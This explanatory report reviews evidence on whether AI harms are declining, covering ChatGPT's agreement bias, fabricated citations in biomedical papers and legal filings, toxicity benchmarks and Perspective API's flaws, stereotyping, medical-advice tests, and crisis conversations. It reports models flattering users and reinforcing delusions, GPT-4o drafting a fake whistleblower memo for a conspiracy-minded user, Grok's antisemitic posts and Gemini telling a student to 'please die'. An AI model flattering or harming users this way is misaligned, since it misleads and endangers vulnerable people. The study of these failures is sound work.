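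Developers rarely disclose model sizes, and a newer model may be smaller than the one it replaced. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research supported each one. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that the free version was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% in mid-2025, when it ran on GPT-5 mini. The share of hypotheses it judged correctly all ten times rose from 66.3% to 72.9%.

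The small gain in accuracy is weak evidence of slow progress, because GPT-5 mini is the small member of its family and the test measures something narrower than factual reliability. ChatGPT recognised unsupported hypotheses only 13.6% of the time in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. For overall accuracy to reach 80%, at least three-quarters of the hypotheses must have been supported, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored at least 76%. Most of ChatGPT's accuracy in both years came from agreeing with the statement it was given, and the newer model agreed with unsupported hypotheses almost as often as the older one.

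Academic publishing adds a delay. Turner points to an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* that compared doctoral students with generative AI but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison may have been sound when the researchers made it, but readers in 2026 could mistake it for a finding about current models. Some studies disagree because they tested models from different years.

### Fewer invented references per model, more in print

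Invented references have so far become more common in published work, even if the newest models almost never produce them.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published the largest count of fabricated references in biomedical papers in *The Lancet*. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases, and found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The rate held at about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began climbing quickly in mid-2024, and reached 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

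A typical paper in the set has about 39 references, so even the latest rate amounts to roughly one fabricated reference in 7,000. The fabricated references are not spread evenly. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Review articles, which doctors often use in writing treatment guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

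According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*, a team from the United States and Finland checked half a million papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and found more than 1,100 suspected fakes, with the share rising over time. That is about 22 per 10,000 papers, a similar level to the 16 or so that Topaz's team found over nearly the same period.

A third audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), produced a far higher number. Yin examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and estimated that 146,932 citations made in 2025 were hallucinated. If these all belong to the audited papers, the rate is at least 590 per 10,000 papers, more than ten times Topaz's highest figure. Three of Yin's four sources consist wholly or largely of preprints, which appear before peer review, and his total is an estimate,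 while Topaz's is a strict count. These differences probably explain part of the gap. The number of invented references remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but all three audits found that it is rising.

Language models are the likely cause, although Topaz and his colleagues do not rule out others, such as changes in how databases index papers or more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). Yin found that invented references were more common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small and early-career teams. The invented references also gave extra credit to men and to researchers who were already prominent.

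The number of invented references in published papers depends on how many authors take references from a model as well as on how often that model invents them. If one author in 100 took references in 2023 from a model that invented half of them, and 30 in 100 did so a few years later with models that invented 5%, the number of invented references would triple even though the rate of invention had fallen to a tenth. Many authors also use older or cheaper models. In the *Nature* report that UA.News relays, Topaz attributes the increase since 2023 partly to older models.

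Papers typically take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the models of mid-to-late 2025. Any changes from the best 2026 models would only begin to appear in later papers.

Topaz became interested in the problem when an AI app he was using to polish one of his papers inserted a fake reference. The reference got past several layers of review before an editor noticed it. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that such references can attribute an invented paper to a real author. An author who asks only for better wording has no particular reason to check the bibliography.

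Courts have seen the same rise. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 that November. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, and judges and opposing lawyers now look for them, so better detection accounts for some of the growth.

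According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, many publishers now use software that automatically searches submitted papers for fake references. If the software works, fake references may soon become rarer in published papers whether or not the models that authors use have improved, which would make counts of them an even less reliable measure of the models.

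## Do models still produce toxic text without provocation?

Researchers also count toxic text mostly with software. Many studies have relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. By this measure, the models of 2020 often continued harmless sentence openings with toxic text. Later models seem to do so much less often, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because Jigsaw changed Perspective in the meantime.

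### The worst of many samples

Most later work copies or adapts the test that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They tested five base models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, one for web text and one for Wikipedia.

They began with an empty prompt, so the model received only a marker for the start of a text. Toxicity researchers call the result "unprompted" text, which is a narrower sense of the word, since ordinary users nearly always type something. Each model wrote 10,000 short passages. To estimate how toxic the worst of 100 passages would be, Gehman and colleagues drew 100 at random, noted the highest score, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. They call this average the expected maximum toxicity. For n passages with scores s₁ to sₙ,

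expected maximum toxicity = average of max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) over the 1,000 draws

All five models produced a passage with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 passages, and most produced one above 0.9 within 1,000. The highest score rises as more passages are sampled, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same number of passages. GPT-2's highest score was 0.44 with 25 passages and 0.65 with 100.

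Gehman and colleagues then took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had the models continue each opening half 25 times. Here the expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all the openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. If the most toxic continuation scores 0.9 for one opening and 0.3 for another, the expected maximum for the two is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 50%.

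| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web | 0.52 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.49 | 44% | 82% |

GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but it did no better. OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's, and that similarity probably matters more than the difference in size.

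These rates make the models look more toxic than a user would have found them. If every opening carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that about 2.7% of single continuations were toxic. The openings also came from an unusually toxic set of sentences. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, so half of the sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the openings did. More than a third of the "non-toxic" openings must therefore be the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Some make an abusive continuation likely, such as those that break off after an opening quotation mark or after "full of".

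### Size and the tone of the prompt

Whether larger base models write more toxic text depends on the prompt. DeepMind tested this on Gopher, a family of models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that after an empty prompt, toxicity was low, slightly below the level in the training data, and did not rise with model size. After toxic prompts, toxicity rose with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off.

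Both results follow from pretraining, which rewards accurate text prediction. Without a prompt, a model that predicts text well should produce abuse about as often as its training text contains it, whatever its size. Given an insult, a better predictor is more likely to continue in the same tone, because abuse tends to follow abuse on the web. Larger Gopher models were also better at identifying toxic comments when asked to.

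*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) found that toxicity rose with model size after non-toxic openings as well as toxic ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) also reports a smooth rise, but it used the same family of models, so it is not independent confirmation. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that its model's continuations closely followed the tone of the opening, whereas human-written continuations became slightly less toxic as the opening became more toxic. It did not compare toxicity across model sizes.

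For Meta's first Llama models, the answer depends heavily on the test. *LLaMA* (2023) reports their average toxicity scores on the RealToxicityPrompts openings, with and without an added request to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased way. *Llama 2* (2023) tested the same models on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about different groups of people.

| Parameters | Average toxicity, plain openings | Average toxicity, with request for politeness | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen |
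|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 | 23.0% |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 | 23.1% |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 | 22.6% |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 | 21.8% |

The largest of the four models is the worst on one test and the best on the other. On the first test, the three smaller models score about the same, so the "increase with size" comes only from the largest. The Llama 2 base models show no trend with size on ToxiGen either, at 21.3%, 26.1%, 21.2% and 24.6% from smallest to largest. In two other open families, the rate rose from 14.5% to 23.4% between the 7 and 40 billion parameter Falcon models but hardly changed with size for MPT.

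The studies also differ in method. Meta took each model's single most likely continuation and averaged the scores, while Gehman and colleagues used the most toxic of 25 continuations. Anthropic used an open-source detector instead of Perspective. Averaging over all the openings can also make a rise that occurs only after toxic openings look like a general one. Model families also differ in their training data, which complicates comparisons between them. Chinchilla and the much larger Gopher were about equally toxic, so Meta's researchers suggested that size may affect toxicity only within a family.

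Empty and neutral prompts are more relevant to ordinary use than toxic ones, and the evidence that model size affects toxicity on them is weak. But people can also send toxic prompts without trying to provoke the model. For example, a woman might paste in an abusive message from her former husband and ask for help with a reply, which gives the model insults it could imitate.

### Filtering the training data

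Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. They tried several remedies on GPT-2. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 samples.

| Treatment of GPT-2 | Empty prompt | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Ban on a list of swear words and slurs | 27% | 43% | 81% |
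| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Banning specific words did little to reduce toxicity, because a model can be abusive without them. Changing the training data helped far more, but after further training on clean text, the model still produced something toxic for nearly a quarter of the non-toxic openings. A method that steers the model word by word had even lower rates, but they were measured with only 10 samples per opening, which makes them look lower. That method also took 14 seconds to write each passage, instead of 0.2.

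A developer can also remove toxic documents before pretraining, but a person or program must decide which documents are toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 29 of which used it to filter training text. Perspective wrongly flags a disproportionate amount of African-American English, writing about gay and transgender people, and reclaimed slurs. A filter built on it therefore removes much harmless text by and about these groups, and the resulting model is likely to understand them less well. If the developer also measures the model's toxicity with Perspective, the test can't reveal this loss.

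Meta did not filter Llama 2's pretraining data for toxicity because its researchers wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and because filtering might accidentally remove some groups from the data. The researchers also observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples in later safety training. This is probably because a model that has seen a lot of abusive text represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to train the model to avoid producing such text. The drawback was that the base models were no less toxic than their competitors, and Meta told developers not to deploy them without substantial safety tuning.

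Filtering training text does not always reduce a model's quality. Du and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on 143 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text that a classifier had picked for its resemblance to Wikipedia and books, and the other on unfiltered web pages. The model trained on filtered text did better on language tasks. Because the filter selected for good writing rather than politeness, this result is not evidence that toxic text can be removed without reducing quality.

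### Instructions and post-training

Even a prompt can change how model size affects toxicity. DeepMind began Gopher's input with a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant and an example conversation. Toxicity then stopped rising with size and tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models with a different toxicity detector. After toxic openings, a prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models than in smaller ones. The same ability makes larger models better at both continuing abusive text and staying in a polite role.

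Asking a model for polite text does not work with every wording. Meta's one-line request for a polite completion lowered toxicity in the three smaller Llama models and raised it in the largest. A base model may treat the request as more text to continue.

Post-training teaches the model to play the polite role by default. Meta's staff wrote a few thousand examples of safe answers to difficult prompts, then switched to preference training, in which they picked the safest of several replies. On a set of safety prompts, replies with very low safety scores became much less common after this training, while helpfulness scores hardly changed. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and Meta had trained the assistant to score well on models of this kind.

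*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), an outside comparison, found a smaller improvement. It ran base models and their post-trained versions on the same mixture of prompt sets and measured the share of outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.8% | 4.1% |

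Although the totals don't show it, the post-trained Llama 2 was more toxic than its base model on three of the six sets, and on one of them its rate rose from 7% to 15%. Post-training made Llama 3.1 less toxic on five of the six. Google's small Gemma models were less toxic than either Llama model both before and after post-training, so differences between developers can be as large as the effect of post-training.

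### Recent models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,200 randomly sampled non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations each. It recorded toxicity probabilities as low as about 1%, compared with about 50% for the models of 2020.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) tested several newer open-weight models on the *DecodingTrust* prompts. The models mostly wrote non-toxic text after non-toxic prompts, but after toxic ones, models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 produced toxic text more than 98% of the time. That rate is close to a worst case, because *DecodingTrust* had picked the toxic prompts that were most effective at drawing out abuse. Models explicitly tuned against toxicity did better.

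There is less evidence for languages other than English. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) tested Llama 2-Chat and another tuned family, Tulu 2, in English and related languages, and could not establish whether size affects toxicity in tuned models. English makes up about 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text, and German, the largest other language that Meta's software identified, makes up 0.17%. A model trained on so little text in these languages is probably worse at recognizing what is offensive in them. The detector, Perspective, can also miss offensive language outside English. Hartmann and colleagues report that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a low score in Hindi can mean that the text is harmless or that the detector missed an insult.

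The public incidents have had causes that such tests do not cover. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. xAI blamed an update to the bot's instructions, which had encouraged it not to fear giving offence and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. A benchmark run on the bare model would not have caught this, because the fault lay in instructions that the company added later. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student who was using it for homework to "please die". Google called the reply nonsensical and said it broke the company's rules. No change to Gemini's instructions is known, so this was probably a rare output that a test with 25 tries per prompt can easily miss.

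### A moving yardstick

Part of the fall from 50% to 1% comes from changes to Perspective, which Jigsaw retrained from time to time without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%, although the text was the same. The ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

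As a rough estimate, if the newer Perspective also flagged only half as many continuations, the chance per continuation would fall from 2.7% to about 1.35%, and the toxicity probability over 25 tries would fall from 50% to about 29%. Drift of that size is far too small to explain a figure of 1%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had adjusted the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, so a text that scores 0.5 there is as likely to be toxic as not. If only 3% of texts are toxic, as might be true of web pages, and nothing else differs, only about 3% of those scoring 0.5 would be toxic, and about 22% of those scoring 0.9. As models produce less toxic text, a growing share of the outputs flagged at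 a given score will therefore be false alarms. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective by reading 100 GPT-2 passages themselves, and agreed with its classification on 80% of them.

Some of Perspective's errors follow a pattern. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective tends to flag people who quote abuse in order to argue against it, and it misses hostility that needs background knowledge to recognise. On tweets by members of the US Congress that human readers had coded for incivility, its best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was 0.33. It also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, which was enough for the short passages of 2020 but covers little more than the opening paragraph of a typical chatbot answer. If the fourth paragraph of an answer contained a polite remark that people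 of a certain nationality make good cleaners, Perspective would not detect it.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which researchers will be unable to score new outputs on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which researchers can use to compare later detectors with it. The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name.

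### Stereotypes

Stereotyping is harder to count because a single output seldom shows it. The sentence "The woman is a nurse" is harmless by itself, but a model that describes women as nurses far more often than it does men is stereotyping. DeepMind's researchers looked for such patterns in Gopher and found no consistent relation between model size and gender bias. Changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence changed the measured bias. The emotional tone of the models' writing about different countries and occupations also showed no clear trend with size. Larger models predicted tweets in African-American English better, but they improved at about the same rate on tweets in white-aligned English, so the gap remained.

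A model can also improve on a task while its bias grows. WinoGender tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and some of its sentences go against gender stereotypes, such as one with a male nurse. On sentences with "he", the smallest Llama model was right 60.8% of the time overall and 55.0% of the time on those that go against the stereotype, a gap of 5.8 points. The largest was right 72.1% and 63.3% of the time, a gap of 8.8 points.

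The clearest example of harm growing with model size comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which tested how well models could predict from short descriptions which defendants in a Florida county would commit another crime. The researchers do not think language models should be used for this, and chose the task to show what harmful abilities a model can acquire unnoticed. Accuracy and racial disparity both rose with size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy. When the description mentioned race, it wrongly predicted a new crime for 30% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

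GLaM is an exception, with 71.7% accuracy both on WinoGender sentences that fit the stereotype and on those that did not. But it still described men and women differently when Du and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "She was very…". Its most common descriptive word for "she" was "pretty", which was not among the top ten for "he".

These results come from models that had little or no post-training. Post-training is better suited to removing insults than stereotypes, because the people and programs that judge replies in preference training usually see one conversation at a time. They can spot an insult that way, but not a tendency to describe women by their looks, which is spread over thousands of replies that each seem fine. Overt toxicity after neutral prompts has fallen to a small fraction of its 2020 level, but stereotyping has not fallen comparably. In Queen and Zou's re-test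 of 50 findings, the tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted longer than most of the failures that have since faded.

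## Is dangerous health and crisis advice becoming rarer?

Dangerous advice is harder to count than toxic text because a reader who does not know the drug cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one. Tests of medical advice therefore depend on doctors, who either grade the replies themselves or write the rules that a judge model applies. On these tests, the best recent models do clearly better than the models of 2024. Newer models also seem safer for people in a mental-health crisis, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and outside studies have found new faults as well as improvements.

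### HealthBench and the worst of 16 answers

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The model writes the next reply in each. Every conversation has its own list of physician-written criteria, about 11 on average, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Some add points for what a good reply should contain, and others subtract points for what it should avoid.

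Suppose a woman writes that her father's speech has been slurred since breakfast. A reply might earn ten points for telling her to call an ambulance and five for asking whether his face droops, and lose eight for suggesting that he sleep it off. A judge model marks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. A reply that recommends both calling an ambulance and letting him sleep it off would score (10 − 8) ÷ 15, or 13%.

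OpenAI's models improved quickly on this measure, from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3. The small GPT-4.1 nano outscored GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Li found that small models have not become better at recalling obscure facts, so the gains in medical advice probably come mostly from reasoning and post-training.

However, a HealthBench score measures how well replies meet a set of criteria, not how often they are dangerous. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. About 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid. A reply can therefore lose most of its points by leaving out content without endangering anybody, and a thorough reply can score well despite one dangerous sentence.

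The average also hides how much a model's answers to the same question vary. HealthBench measures this with a worst-of-k score. The model answers each conversation k times, and only the lowest score counts:

worst-of-k = average over all conversations of min(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

This measure takes the lowest score among several answers, much as the expected maximum toxicity that Gehman and colleagues used takes the highest toxicity among several outputs. If a model gives a bad answer one time in 20, its average hardly suffers, but 16 answers will include at least one bad one 56% of the time. With 16 answers per conversation, o3's score fell by about a third, to roughly 40%. That is still above GPT-4o's average for a single answer, so reliability had improved too, but o3's worst answers scored well below its average. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because taking the minimum also picks out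 answers that the judge model marked too harshly. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* also reports that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

OpenAI also released HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The best score was 32% at publication, and GPT-5 reached 46.2% three months later. Small open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters still score close to zero. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' real chats with a model.

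### Errors of omission

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to counting dangerous replies. It uses 100 cases from ten specialties, based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect patients' identities. The test lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it fails to recommend a necessary one.

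In the first version of the study, the worst of 31 models made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors, so models more often failed to order a critical test than prescribed a dangerous drug.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who only offers reassurance. This doctor made a severe error in about 29% of the 100 cases, a higher share than any model. GPT-4o mini and o4-mini made more severe errors in total, about 40 each compared with the doctor's 29, but in fewer cases. A patient would mostly care whether there was an error in his own case, which favours measuring the share of cases with an error.

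Neither newer nor larger models were reliably safer. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's age, size or ability to reason predicted its results. Size and reasoning predicted only restraint, which meant recommending fewer actions of doubtful value. This is limited evidence against progress, because nearly all the models came out within about a year of each other and developers had not disclosed the sizes of many of them, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

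The 2026 version of the study tests 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. It adds ten variants of each case, which change details that should not affect the advice. The share of cases with a potentially severe error now ranges from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions account for more than 80% of severe errors. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues changed the judge model. But a doctor who does nothing would now err in 37% of cases, up from 29%, which suggests that the new version is, if anything, harsher. The best system's error rate fell from about a third of that doctor's rate to less than a tenth. The worst system's rate is in the same range as before, so which model a patient uses matters more than it did.

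In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) answered that it was reasonable to try again with preventive medication and a slower infusion. GPT-5.5 (2026) advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

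In this version the clinical search tools did better than general-purpose models. Researchers at NYU Langone found the opposite, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two clinical tools on 100 questions from physicians, with answers graded for safety as well as correctness. Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models did best when the prompt asked for a complete plan, while several clinical tools did better without that request.

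The error rates measure potential harm, assuming a doctor treats the reply as a complete plan. The judge model often counts an action as omitted when the reply only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up. A doctor would supply much of this automatically, but a patient asking at home might not.

### From good answers to good decisions

Patients ask different questions from doctors, and the evidence on patients' questions is older. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the replies were unsafe, depending on the model.

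A safe reply helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then said what might be wrong and whether to see a doctor, call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

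On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people who did not use a model. Some people left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion out of the reply. The models were from 2024, and a newer one that asks about missing symptoms could do better, but a rise in HealthBench scores is not enough to show that it would.

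Doctors also miss some of the benefit of a model's advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for six cases each, with and without GPT-5.4. Access to the model improved their plans, but many barely used it, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out the model's good recommendations. Adding all its suggestions would have produced better plans than either the doctors' or the model's.

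### OpenAI's figures on crisis conversations

A person in a mental-health crisis may be unable to judge a chatbot's reply. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to improve its replies to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with earlier ones in three ways.

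| Type of conversation | Replies that met OpenAI's standard on difficult tests, August → October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in undesired replies in production traffic | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | about 80% | 42% fewer |

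All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. On the tests for severe symptoms, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so part of the gain probably comes from the choice of cases.

The clinicians' ratings are the only ones in the table that rest on human judgement, and they show the smallest gains. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. If the October update then removed 65% of the rest, the updated model should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found only 39% fewer. The gap may exist because the clinicians saw unusually difficult conversations, and they may also have objected to replies that OpenAI's rules allow. They agreed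 on only 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI's estimates for production traffic matter most for ordinary users, but nobody outside the company can check them. OpenAI published the relative fall in bad replies but not the share of replies that were bad before or after it. It also estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With hundreds of millions of users, these are still large numbers of people.

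The update that made the model safer for people in crisis also made it slightly less reliable on factual questions. On SimpleQA, its error rate rose from 49% to 52% and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests part of its standard pre-release checks. In that model's system card, OpenAI describes the tests as close to a worst case, since they are typically very long conversations in which earlier replies, taken from older models, already contain bad behaviour. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also using the simulated difficult users described earlier and grading every reply. These changes probably make the tests more realistic, but they mean Astra's scores can't be compared with those of October 2025. The published record supports a large improvement in autumn 2025 but does not show how much has changed since.

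### Better at noticing danger, worse at holding back

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an outside study, found a more mixed picture. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. The study tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten turns each, about subjects such as losing a job, panic attacks and loneliness. Each model went through every conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

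The models' average empathy scores were almost the same, between 8.73 and 8.83. Two other measures moved in opposite directions.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

These differences look small because most replies in most conversations were fine, but they were much larger at particular moments. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third replies, and in some runs it scored 0 or 1. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth reply, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87. Averaging over the whole conversation hides such moments because every model did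 well near the end, once the danger was obvious.

GPT-4o avoided giving advice that should come from a professional more consistently than GPT-5-mini did. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. GPT-5-mini recognised that something was wrong but sometimes gave too much advice.

The study doesn't establish that newer generations in general behave this way. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are small models and GPT-4o was a full-size one, so size could have caused some of the decline in advice safety. The scores come from one judge model and weren't checked against human ratings, and each model had only five attempts at each conversation. The large gap in crisis detection is more convincing because it appeared in several conversations and agrees with OpenAI's own ratings.

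### Conversations that feed a delusion

Some users become convinced of something untrue over hours of conversation, and the chatbot encourages them. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to such users. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user who believed in a vaccine conspiracy, had delusions of grandeur or was developing a pseudo-scientific theory. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in the ordinary chat interface, where human assistants copied the messages by hand, and through the API, which programmers use.

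Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (escalating the drama, reinforcing the delusion, flattering the user and giving harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3.

In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. In the vaccine conversation, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, then a fake company denial. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, which is what a user who is getting worse needs.

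GPT-5 was still far from safe. It flattered the simulated user almost once per reply on average, more often than it pushed back. Its tendency to escalate was low on average but varied a lot between conversations, so a few went much worse than average. At one point the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital while still typing, and GPT-5 responded positively without questioning it.

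The API results changed the conclusion. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, and it suggested outside help about 40 times less often. OpenAI offers these API versions so that developers can evaluate the models in ChatGPT, and researchers usually test them because it is much cheaper. The gap may be partly due to a system that OpenAI began testing in September 2025. ChatGPT may switch to a different model partway through a sensitive conversation, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). Some replies in the "GPT-4o" chats could therefore have come from GPT-5, in which case the real difference between the two models is larger than the threefold one in the chat interface.

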